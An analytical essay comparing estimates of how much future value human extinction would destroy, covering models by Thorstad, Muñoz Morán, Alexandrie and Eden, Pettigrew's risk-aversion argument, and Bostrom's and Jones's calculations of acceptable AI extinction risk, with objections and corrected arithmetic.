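The same effect makes tiny changes in the risk look valuable. Pettigrew imagines a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. With 9 quintillion years of life at stake, it would save about 9,000 years on average, while the same money spent on malaria nets would save 630. Beckstead, Singer and Wage defend multiplying a small probability by a large loss. They argue that nobody sensible would ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear meltdown. But engineers can estimate that chance from tests and experience, and nobody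 has comparable evidence about a one-in-a-million-billion change in the chance of extinction.

Newberry also gives a total for an "extremely conservative" reader, who sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and expects digital people to get only a trillionth of humanity's resources. He reports an expected 10^28 lives, but multiplying his inputs gives about 10^23, which is 100,000 times lower. A ratio based on the corrected figure would still be about 10 trillion. Newberry makes a similar error in the opposite direction when he counts biological people in the Milky Way. Multiplying the Solar System's population by the number of stars should give about 10^30 lives per century, but he reports 10^25.

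Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 17% over the next century and 50% over the long run. Newberry doubts that such risks shorten the expected future, because they can remove at most a million years, whereas controlling them could add hundreds of millions. If humanity had a 50% chance of an early end, a 49% chance of lasting a million years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion, it would last about 10.5 million years on average, and nearly all of that would come from the 1% chance. The length of the expected future therefore depends mainly on whether people can reduce the risk to almost nothing and keep it there.

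An expected count can also be far from the most likely outcome. One example is the Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed as a reason to expect a short future. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If each of us is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of all human births, there is a 10% chance that we are in the first tenth, and so a 10% chance that the total will exceed a trillion. By the same reasoning, there is a 50% chance that fewer than 100 billion people are still to come. A future of 100 billion people would make the ratio about 12.

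Newberry replies that the Doomsday Argument is highly contentious. One rival principle holds that a person is more likely to exist at all if more people exist overall, which exactly cancels the argument's support for a short future. He adds that the argument gives only a starting estimate, to combine with other evidence. It also implies that the chance of total births exceeding k times the number so far is 1 in k. The average of such a distribution is infinite, so someone could accept the argument, think a short future likely and still calculate an infinite expected loss.

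A long future could also be a bad one, in which case more future lives would make it worse. Pettigrew supposes that a donation lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by a tiny amount, 6ε. This raises the probability of a long happy future by 3ε, a mediocre one by 2ε and a long miserable one by ε. If these futures are worth 100, 20 and −100, and early extinction is worth zero, the donation adds 300ε + 40ε − 100ε = 240ε in expected value, so an ordinary expected-value calculation clearly favours survival.

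Pettigrew thinks morality should give extra weight to bad outcomes, because many of the people affected are averse to risk. As a rough illustration, if the miserable future counted four times as heavily, the total would be 300 + 40 − 400, or −60. He concludes that a risk-averse person should work to hasten extinction. This result depends on his assumption that a sixth of the futures saved would be miserable, for which he offers only speculative reasons. But his argument shows that the value of the lost future is the number of lives multiplied by their average quality, and the published counts give only the number of lives.

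### How risk and growth change the total

Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, build the chance of survival into their sums. They assume that human activity carries the same probability of extinction, R, every year. Humanity's expected remaining years are then the sum of

i × (1 − R)^(i − 1) × R

over every year i up to 1.6 million, the lifespan they take from *Homo erectus*. They adjust the probabilities to add up to one. They then halve R from 2026 to 2125 and calculate how many expected years this adds.

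Experts' forecasts, converted into yearly risks, give values for R from about 0.07% to 1.5%. Within that range, halving the risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival. For a steady population of 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion years of life.

The gain is similar at very different levels of risk. Halving an annual extinction risk R for 100 years removes a total risk of about 50 × R. Each extinction avoided saves about 1 ÷ R years, which is humanity's expected survival time under a constant risk. Multiplying the two cancels R and leaves a gain of about 50 years. A closer approximation, (1 − e^(−50R)) ÷ R, reproduces both ends of the range.

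This also explains why, to their surprise, the gain barely changes when they shorten the horizon from 1.6 million years to 10,000. At the risks they consider most plausible, humanity can expect to last only about 70 to 1,400 years, so it rarely gets near either horizon. The amount of effort matters much more than the horizon. At the lower risks, cutting R by a quarter adds about 25 years, and cutting it by three quarters adds about 75.

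Tseng and colleagues give two conflicting ranges for the benefit, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion. They value each year of life at world output per person, $13,138. Multiplying that by the years saved gives about $3,900 to $5,400 trillion, so the higher range is closer to what their stated assumptions imply.

Over 1.6 million years, even slow growth can matter more than anything else in the model. A population growing by 0.0001% a year would end up five times as large. At 0.001% it would be nine million times as large, and at 0.1% the number of people would have more than 700 digits. Tseng and colleagues found that population growth above 0.1%, or growth in income per person above 0.01%, made their totals enormous. The world's population is now growing by 0.85% a year, so nobody can simply extend current trends. Extinction risk counteracts growth. When the yearly risk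 is higher than the growth rate, the chance of survival shrinks faster than the population grows, and extra growth adds little.

They also found that a higher discount rate lowers the benefit, but their method fails at any rate above 0.0001% a year, giving negative values for some of the benefits. They attribute this partly to the way they adjust the probabilities, which counts only futures in which humanity dies out within 1.6 million years. The adjustment makes little difference at high risks, where extinction within that time is almost certain. At a yearly risk of one in a billion, their formula gives the policy about 25 extra years, although halving that risk for a century would add only about a month.

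Tseng and colleagues' assumptions imply a far smaller future than the counts of possible lives do. With 8.4 billion people and a constant extinction risk in their plausible range, humanity could expect between 0.57 and 11.5 trillion more years of life. People now alive have about 267 billion of those years, so future people would have only about as many at the highest risk and 42 times as many at the lowest. Tseng and colleagues also give no weight to any species that might succeed ours, which excludes most of the digital minds in Newberry's and Bostrom's totals.

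These low ratios come from assuming that the danger never passes. If the yearly risk stayed at 1.5% for a century and then fell to one in a million, the ratio would rise from 1 to about 7,000. Humanity would have only about a 22% chance of surviving the century, but if it did, it could expect to last about a million years.

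## The view that the lost future adds little

If humanity would otherwise last another million years at today's population, the future-to-present ratio is about 25,000, counted in years of life. Some people put it far lower, and may do so because they think that unborn people lose nothing by extinction or that humanity will probably die out before long anyway. Others doubt that extinction is so much worse than a disaster with survivors, or that the future would be good.

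On a person-affecting view, the unborn lose nothing, so the ratio is close to zero and the multiplier for a developer with 5,000 staff stays at 1.64 million. The main reply is that this view also excuses choices that nearly everyone condemns. Suppose a government can either conserve its topsoil or use it up. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the two policies lead to entirely different populations. If the government uses up the soil, its future citizens will be poor, but none of them would have existed otherwise, so the policy is worse for nobody. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Anyone who condemns the policy must accept that one future can be worse than another without being worse for anyone, and an empty future might then be worse too. But someone could compare two inhabited futures by how well people live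 in them and see no loss in an empty one.

### A danger that never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and questions how long the future will be. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model by Toby Ord in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is the sum

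S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying every term by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from S therefore leaves only the first term, so r × S = 1 − r, and

**Expected further centuries = (1 − r) ÷ r**

If the risk in every century were about one in six, Ord's estimate for the next one, humanity could expect five more centuries. With 8.2 billion people alive at any time, that is 4.1 trillion years of life. People now alive have about 328 billion years left if they average 40 each, so the ratio of the two totals is about 12. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity could expect 999 more centuries, and the ratio would be about 2,500.

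A ratio of 12 is far smaller than 25,000, but most of the loss would still be in the future. It would raise the multiplier for 5,000 staff from 1.64 million to about 21 million. The future would be worth less than what people now alive would lose only if the risk were well above 50% per century.

Thorstad focuses mainly on the value of reducing the risk. As in the model by Tseng and colleagues, this value doesn't depend on the starting risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries, so halving it is worth half a century whether the risk started at 20% or 2%.

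Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one more century. A project that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The loss from each percentage point of extinction risk that an AI system adds depends on the other dangers humanity faces. In Ord's simple model, an extra percentage point of risk this century shortens civilization's expected future by five years if the existing risk is 20% per century, and by 50 years if it is 2%. People who are pessimistic about the other dangers should therefore put a lower value on the future that an AI disaster would destroy.

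These results change a great deal if later centuries are worth more because they have more people or better lives. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the first, and with quadratic growth, 100 times as much. The table applies Thorstad's formulas for the value of the future and divides by the 40 years that people now alive have left on average.

| Risk per century | Ratio with no growth | Ratio with linear growth | Ratio with quadratic growth |
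|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 12 | 75 | 825 |
| 2% | 120 | 6,100 | 610,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 2.5 million | 5 billion |

A high risk reduces the benefit of growth, because humanity is unlikely to reach the most valuable centuries. Thorstad also warns against assuming long periods of growth, since demographers expect the population to shrink eventually. He gives later lives the same weight as present ones, but a risk of one in six per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.18% a year.

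### What a safer future requires

The usual reply is that the risk may be high only for a while. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to control its new powers. A species that survives that period may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to s. Humanity gets through the dangerous period with probability (1 − r)^N, and the expected number of further centuries is

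[1 − (1 − r)^N] × (1 − r) ÷ r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − s) ÷ s

The table shows the future-to-present ratio when the risk starts at one in six and the value of a century stays constant.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 180 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| 10 centuries | 50 | 410 | 4,000 |
| 50 centuries | 13 | 13 | 15 |

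A high ratio requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of surviving it, so low risk afterwards hardly matters. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving. The second will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

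The same two conditions determine the value of prevention. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his table and formula both give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall, and finds none of them strong enough. One is that humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that the largest countries already contain at least a twentieth of humanity, so if unity led them to care about everyone, preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to them. He thinks that is far too little.

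Another reason to expect the risk to fall is economic. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, and they have more to lose. They therefore spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls toward zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But the risk in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists worry mostly about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can push one toward it. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

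The third reason is that people may settle other planets. That would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile AI system that had taken over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period, for instance by letting a single system manage every other risk. This omission affects the multiplier for AI developers, because anyone who expects a safe AI system to protect humanity for millions of years should also think that an unsafe one could destroy a future of that length.

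Another reply is that nobody knows the long-run risk, and averaging over several possibilities favors the low ones. The economist Nicholas Stern used a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at a tenth of that rate about 10,000. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

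The critique also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a 1% chance would add an expected 10 million years and bring the ratio to about 250,000. The ratio stays near 12 only if that chance is extremely low. Thorstad's criticisms of the arguments from wisdom, growth and space settlement are reasons to doubt that humanity will become safe soon, but they do not show that the chance is that low.

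The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the importance of reducing extinction risk in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers. That paper argues that people who imagine a billion-year future forget how many chances humanity would have to die out along the way. The post gives the example of a 0.001% risk of extinction every thousand years. A billion years contains a million such periods, and humanity would have only a 0.0045% chance of surviving them all. Yet it could still expect to last about 100 million years, which gives a ratio of 2.5 million. Repeated risk makes a billion-year future very unlikely, but in this example it shortens humanity's expected future only tenfold, and the level of the risk matters far more.

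The dispute remains open. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (May 2025), Mathers asked other supporters of work on extinction risk whether anyone had a convincing answer.

### Twenty paths of risk and growth

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends the model Ord and Thorstad used. He measures time in years instead of centuries and lets a safety measure's effect last anywhere from one year to thousands of years.

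In one example, the risk of extinction is 0.22% a year for the next century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Muñoz Morán stops counting after 10,000 years. The future is then worth about 5,117 years of the world as it is today, and the ratio is about 130. Without the cutoff, the future would be worth about 8,100 years and the ratio would be about 200. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year forever, the future would be worth about 450 years and the ratio would be 11.

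Muñoz Morán then combines four paths of risk with five paths of growth and calculates, for each of the 20 combinations, the value of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. The table gives the results in years of today's world. In the last column, growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a maximum.

| Path of risk | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Growth up to a maximum |
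|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period, then low | 0.009 | 0.9 | 180 | 55,000 | 8,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 150 | 44,000 | 7,000 |
| Gradually falling | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 200 |

The same safety measure is worth about four hours of today's world if risk stays constant and there is no growth, but 55,000 years, or about 100 million times as much, if there is only one dangerous period and growth is cubic. Growth could be cubic if people settled space at a steady speed in every direction, since the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time.

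Growth and safety increase each other's effect. Replacing constant risk with a single dangerous period multiplies the value by about 18 if there is no growth, but by about 160,000 if growth is cubic. With one dangerous period, going from no growth to cubic growth multiplies the value by about six million. (Muñoz Morán gives 11 million, which does not match his table.) Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth.

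The value of a safety measure also depends on how long it works. With one dangerous period and no growth, extending the measure's effect from one year to 50 makes it 50 times as valuable, but extending the effect from 50 years to 500 only a little more than doubles its value. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures would have large effects for more than 50 years, because laws and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing later anyway.

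Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the work, concludes that vast values appear only in certain scenarios, each of which depends on many assumptions. The largest estimates therefore shouldn't be treated as settled, but the average can still be large. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to cubic growth with a single dangerous period would still value the safety measure at about 550 years of today's world.

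### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Parfit's claim that extinction is far worse than near-extinction assumes that survivors would restore the population. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) find that this assumption holds in only one of the three population models they consider.

An imaginary island has 1,000 people and 1,000 machines, and couples there have just enough children to keep the population steady. A storm kills 500 people and destroys 500 machines. Each survivor still has one machine, so wages and wealth per person are the same as before. If wages and wealth determine family size, each surviving couple will have as many children as it would have had without the storm. The population will stay at 500, and every later generation will be half the size it would have been. Alexandrie and Eden give the example of a nuclear war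 that kills half of humanity and destroys half of its capital.

Now suppose the storm kills 500 people but leaves every machine intact. Each survivor has two machines, so each produces more and earns a higher wage. Richer couples can afford more children (the income effect). But they also lose more wages when they take time off work to raise a child, which encourages them to have fewer (the substitution effect).

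The Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, includes both effects. When Alexandrie and Eden run it with typical numbers, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%. After a larger loss, the substitution effect is stronger and the population shrinks further. In another model, social norms, not wages, determine family size, so the population stays at its new level until the norms change.

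The Malthusian model is the exception. Natural resources such as farmland limit the population, so when half the people die, each survivor has twice as much land. Incomes rise and couples have more children until the land is as crowded as before.

| Model | Half the people die | Half the people die and half the machines break |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Population stays at half | Population stays at half |
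| Barro-Becker | Population falls below half | Population stays at half |
| Malthusian | Population recovers | Population recovers if the land is unharmed |

Parfit's comparison reverses if the population never recovers. If a war killed 99% of people and destroyed 99% of capital, every later generation would then be 1% of its normal size. The war would remove 99% of future lives, and killing the survivors would remove the last 1%. The first loss would be 99 times as large as the second, the same ratio as when counting only the deaths.

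This weakens the claim that extinction is uniquely bad by making near-extinction worse, since near-extinction would also mean a permanent loss of future people. It does not make the loss from extinction any smaller. Alexandrie and Eden also rely on a vast future when they compare ways to spend money. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and they add $40,000 of new capital so that wealth per person does not fall. If the population stayed higher forever and humanity could expect 10^24 future lives, $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times as many as the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate for $100 spent on preventing engineered pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally.

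The best reply is that a population model that works for modern economies may not hold for thousands of years. If something limits how many people the Earth or the galaxy can support, the survivors' population would catch up even if it grew very slowly. At 0.1% a year, a population grows a hundredfold in about 4,600 years, which is less than half a percent of a million-year future. Alexandrie and Eden accept that Malthusian conditions could return, either because groups with large families come to dominate or because AI expands the economy until it runs short of energy or land. They also note that cloning or digital minds could make today's models of family size irrelevant.

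Population trends could reduce the future-to-present ratio more directly. Alexandrie and Eden note that fertility in many high- and middle-income countries is already too low to maintain their populations. If the world's population shrank by 1% a year forever, the future would contain only as many years of life as a century at today's population. The ratio would be about 2.5, even without disasters. But this too assumes that a trend continues for centuries, and a small group with larger families could eventually reverse the decline.

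### Risk aversion

Pettigrew favors extinction on grounds of risk aversion, even though the future would probably be good. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice, in which people can reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes.

Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve ranks higher in a standard calculation because its average is 50, but it seems reasonable for her to prefer the certain 49.

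One version of Buchak's theory weights the best outcome by its probability raised to the power 1.5. A 50% chance of 100 species then counts as much as about 35 species for certain. The worst outcome gets more weight than its probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster counts as about 1.5 in a billion. Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures, where one unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life.

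| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 1 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | About 99.9% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 1 billion |

His donation to prevent extinction raises the probability of the long happy future by 3 in 10 billion and of the long miserable one by 1 in 10 billion. The standard calculation adds 3 billion units for happiness and subtracts 1 billion for misery, a net gain of 2 billion. The risk-averse person counts the extra happiness as only about 4.5 million units and the extra misery as about 1.5 billion, so on this weighting the donation does more harm than good.

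But this result is about a small change, and the same person would still consider certain extinction a terrible loss. In the standard calculation, the four futures together are worth about 2 × 10^13 units. With the risk-averse weights, they are worth about 10^13, which is still ten million times the value of an outcome in which humanity goes extinct within a century. Risk aversion therefore only roughly halves the future-to-present ratio.

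The two results differ because a sixth of the futures the donation saves are miserable, compared with only one in a billion of the original futures. Pettigrew reasons that efforts to secure a good future could go wrong, as when researchers make a virus more dangerous to study it. An AI disaster might instead destroy good and bad futures in their original proportions, in which case the risk-averse person would want to prevent it.

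However, the total is very sensitive to the chance of a miserable future. It becomes negative if that chance exceeds about 1 in 1.5 million with the risk-averse weights, or about 1 in 500,000 in the standard calculation. Nobody can estimate such probabilities nearly that precisely, so someone who accepts these values cannot be sure that the future is worth having.

Pettigrew also thinks that even people who are comfortable with risk should make this choice cautiously, because it affects others. He describes a leader roped to seven climbers near the top of a mountain. Five of the eight would accept the danger of going on, but three would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone making a choice that could injure people should give extra weight to those who least want to take the risk.

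Some critics reject Buchak's theory because it can lead to choices that are certain to turn out worse. Suppose Sheila plans two trips and can visit a safe or a risky reserve on each. One of the risky reserves has 100 new species and the other has none, but she doesn't know which. If she chooses the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, but if she chooses the risky one both times, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knew about both trips in advance, she would consider them together and take both risks.

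Another reply is that great art and science add value to a happy future, while nothing makes a miserable future worse to the same degree. If art and science add enough value, even a risk-averse person should want humanity to survive. Pettigrew accepts that this reply might work but finds it a little ad hoc.

### Animals

The future could also be bad for animals even if it were good for people. Pettigrew thinks counting animals and conscious machines would change his argument little, because it would add happy minds to a good future and suffering to a bad one. But he recognizes that people may go on neglecting other species, as they do now on factory farms.

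Suppose each year of human life adds one unit of wellbeing and the farming that supports it causes 0.4 units of suffering. If humanity can expect five more centuries, counting this suffering lowers the future-to-present ratio from about 12 to about 7. If the farming causes 1.2 units of suffering instead, the future has negative value, and extinction would prevent more suffering than wellbeing.

The best reply is that farming may change. If the suffering stayed at 1.2 units for two centuries and then stopped, the ratio would be about 8, even with a one-in-six risk of extinction every century. If the risk were lower, the good centuries would outweigh the bad ones by much more. Human extinction would also leave wild animals without anyone who might one day reduce their suffering.

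Muñoz Morán's 20 scenarios leave out both animals and futures with negative value. They show how much the value of survival depends on risk and growth if the future is good, but rapid growth would make a bad future worse just as quickly.

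## The view that benefits to living people must be set against the loss

An AI system that worked as intended could cure diseases and make people much richer, so the decision to build it depends on these benefits as well as the losses from extinction. On this view, a multiplier in the thousands or millions is a poor guide to whether to build the system, because success might benefit as many people as failure would kill.

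People who hold this view disagree mainly about the acceptable risk. Suppose success would leave living people better off by G than if nobody ever built the system, and extinction would cost them L. If the probability of extinction is p, going ahead is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L. The two are equal when

**Acceptable risk = G ÷ (G + L)**

A gain as large as the loss makes the acceptable risk 50%. A gain one-hundredth as large makes it about 1%.

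### A break-even risk of 97%

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might develop treatments that reverse aging.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. (Global life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is just over 30.) With superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching the system kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

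(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. In the formula above, G is 1,360 years and L is 40.

If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. The size of the medical gain matters more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom's model shows only that a launch at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and he does not recommend taking that risk. He adopts a person-affecting view to find out what the interests of existing people imply, and leaves later generations for future work. On the forum LessWrong, where he also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a commenter that it could be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable, although his own table of these figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

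Counting later generations can reverse the result. Suppose success would lengthen the lives of people now alive but make no difference to anyone born later. If the future-to-present ratio is 12, the loss from extinction is equivalent to 520 years of life for each living person, and the acceptable risk is 72%. If the ratio is 25,000, the acceptable risk is about 0.14%. The acceptable risk would be higher if superintelligence also protected later generations from other dangers.

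### Waiting for a safer system

The 97% figure assumes that the only choices are to launch now or never. If safety research is making the system less dangerous, people can also wait, but about 2.5% of them will die in each year of delay. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + δ)

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (2.5% a year), m₁ is the death rate after it (0.07%) and δ is the rate at which the risk falls. This is almost the same as the earlier λ ÷ (λ + δ), with people's ordinary death rate as λ. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best risk at launch is about 19%.

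| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits come in between.

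Discounting lowers the acceptable risk because most of the extra years are far away. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The break-even risk for a launch now or never falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 72%. Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. This describes anyone who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

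| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait from 20%, if the risk falls 10% a year | Wait from 50%, if the risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | Between 50% and 80% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

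Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 10%. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should build the system quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

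The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the basic model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

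### Objections to Bostrom's model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only existing people and ignores most of what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

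Answering a similar objection on LessWrong, Bostrom said that people can analyze the tradeoffs without settling who should decide, just as a patient can study the odds of an operation before choosing. But people, unlike the patient, could not opt out of a superintelligence that a company launched for the whole world. The break-even risk therefore cannot justify a company's acting without the public's agreement.

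Häggström also worries that readers will take the paper as support for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can reply that he only explored one moral view. Bostrom defends this approach as a way to study a complicated ethical question one part at a time. He describes the person-affecting view as one possible member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have some influence.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit commented that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors waiting, but concern for elderly parents favors hurrying. He had argued in the paper that these two concerns roughly cancel out. He accepted that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis.

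Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considered a case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. People who care only about themselves should wait eight months, and can then expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait 11 years, until the risk had fallen to about 6%, and still expect 1,008.

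Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. He also thought that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people alive lived out happy lives. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right, and the distinction matters because if the future is long enough, future lives can together outweigh the gains to the living even if each is given only a small weight.

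Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this abhorrent, yet in one way it is better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. He repeated that the simplest model leaves out many important factors.

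The model also assumes that everyone would get the longer life. One commenter considered a case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about 0.0005 years, so the acceptable risk for humanity would be about 1 in 80,000. For everyone left out, any added risk would be a pure loss. Others noted that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used AI to enslave the rest. That would make the loss, L, larger than 40 years and lower the acceptable risk.

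Several commenters preferred other ways to extend life, such as ordinary medical research or freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make a longer wait worthwhile, but he doubted that many people would choose to be frozen and noted that longevity medicine had advanced slowly.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should keep developing AI if it brings faster economic growth and a risk of extinction. He supposes that AI will raise growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but might kill everyone. In his later summary of the results, the acceptable risk of extinction is 33% for people with log utility and 2% or less for people who are more averse to risk.

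Utility here means the satisfaction people get from consumption. Its curvature describes how quickly the satisfaction from an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Satisfaction rises slowly but has no upper limit. With stronger curvature, each doubling adds less than the one before, and satisfaction approaches a ceiling. Economists measure curvature by relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility.

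Suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units of satisfaction, and a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01 units. With log utility, consuming a hundred times as much adds 4.6 units, and the acceptable risk for that gain is 4.6 ÷ 10.6, or about 43%. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7 units, so even unlimited wealth would add only 1 unit, and nobody should accept a risk above 1 in 7, or about 14%. Jones explains that people who already live well need more years to enjoy it rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

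Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) describes a simple version of the model in which a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each extra year raises both consumption and the probability of extinction. Suppose a year of use adds 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. With log utility, that year adds 0.1 units of satisfaction and puts 1% of total satisfaction at risk. At first, that 1% is only 0.06 units, so the planner continues until total satisfaction reaches 10 units, when 1% is 0.1 units. This takes 40 years, and the accumulated risk is then 33%. With a risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, at an accumulated risk of about 2.4%.

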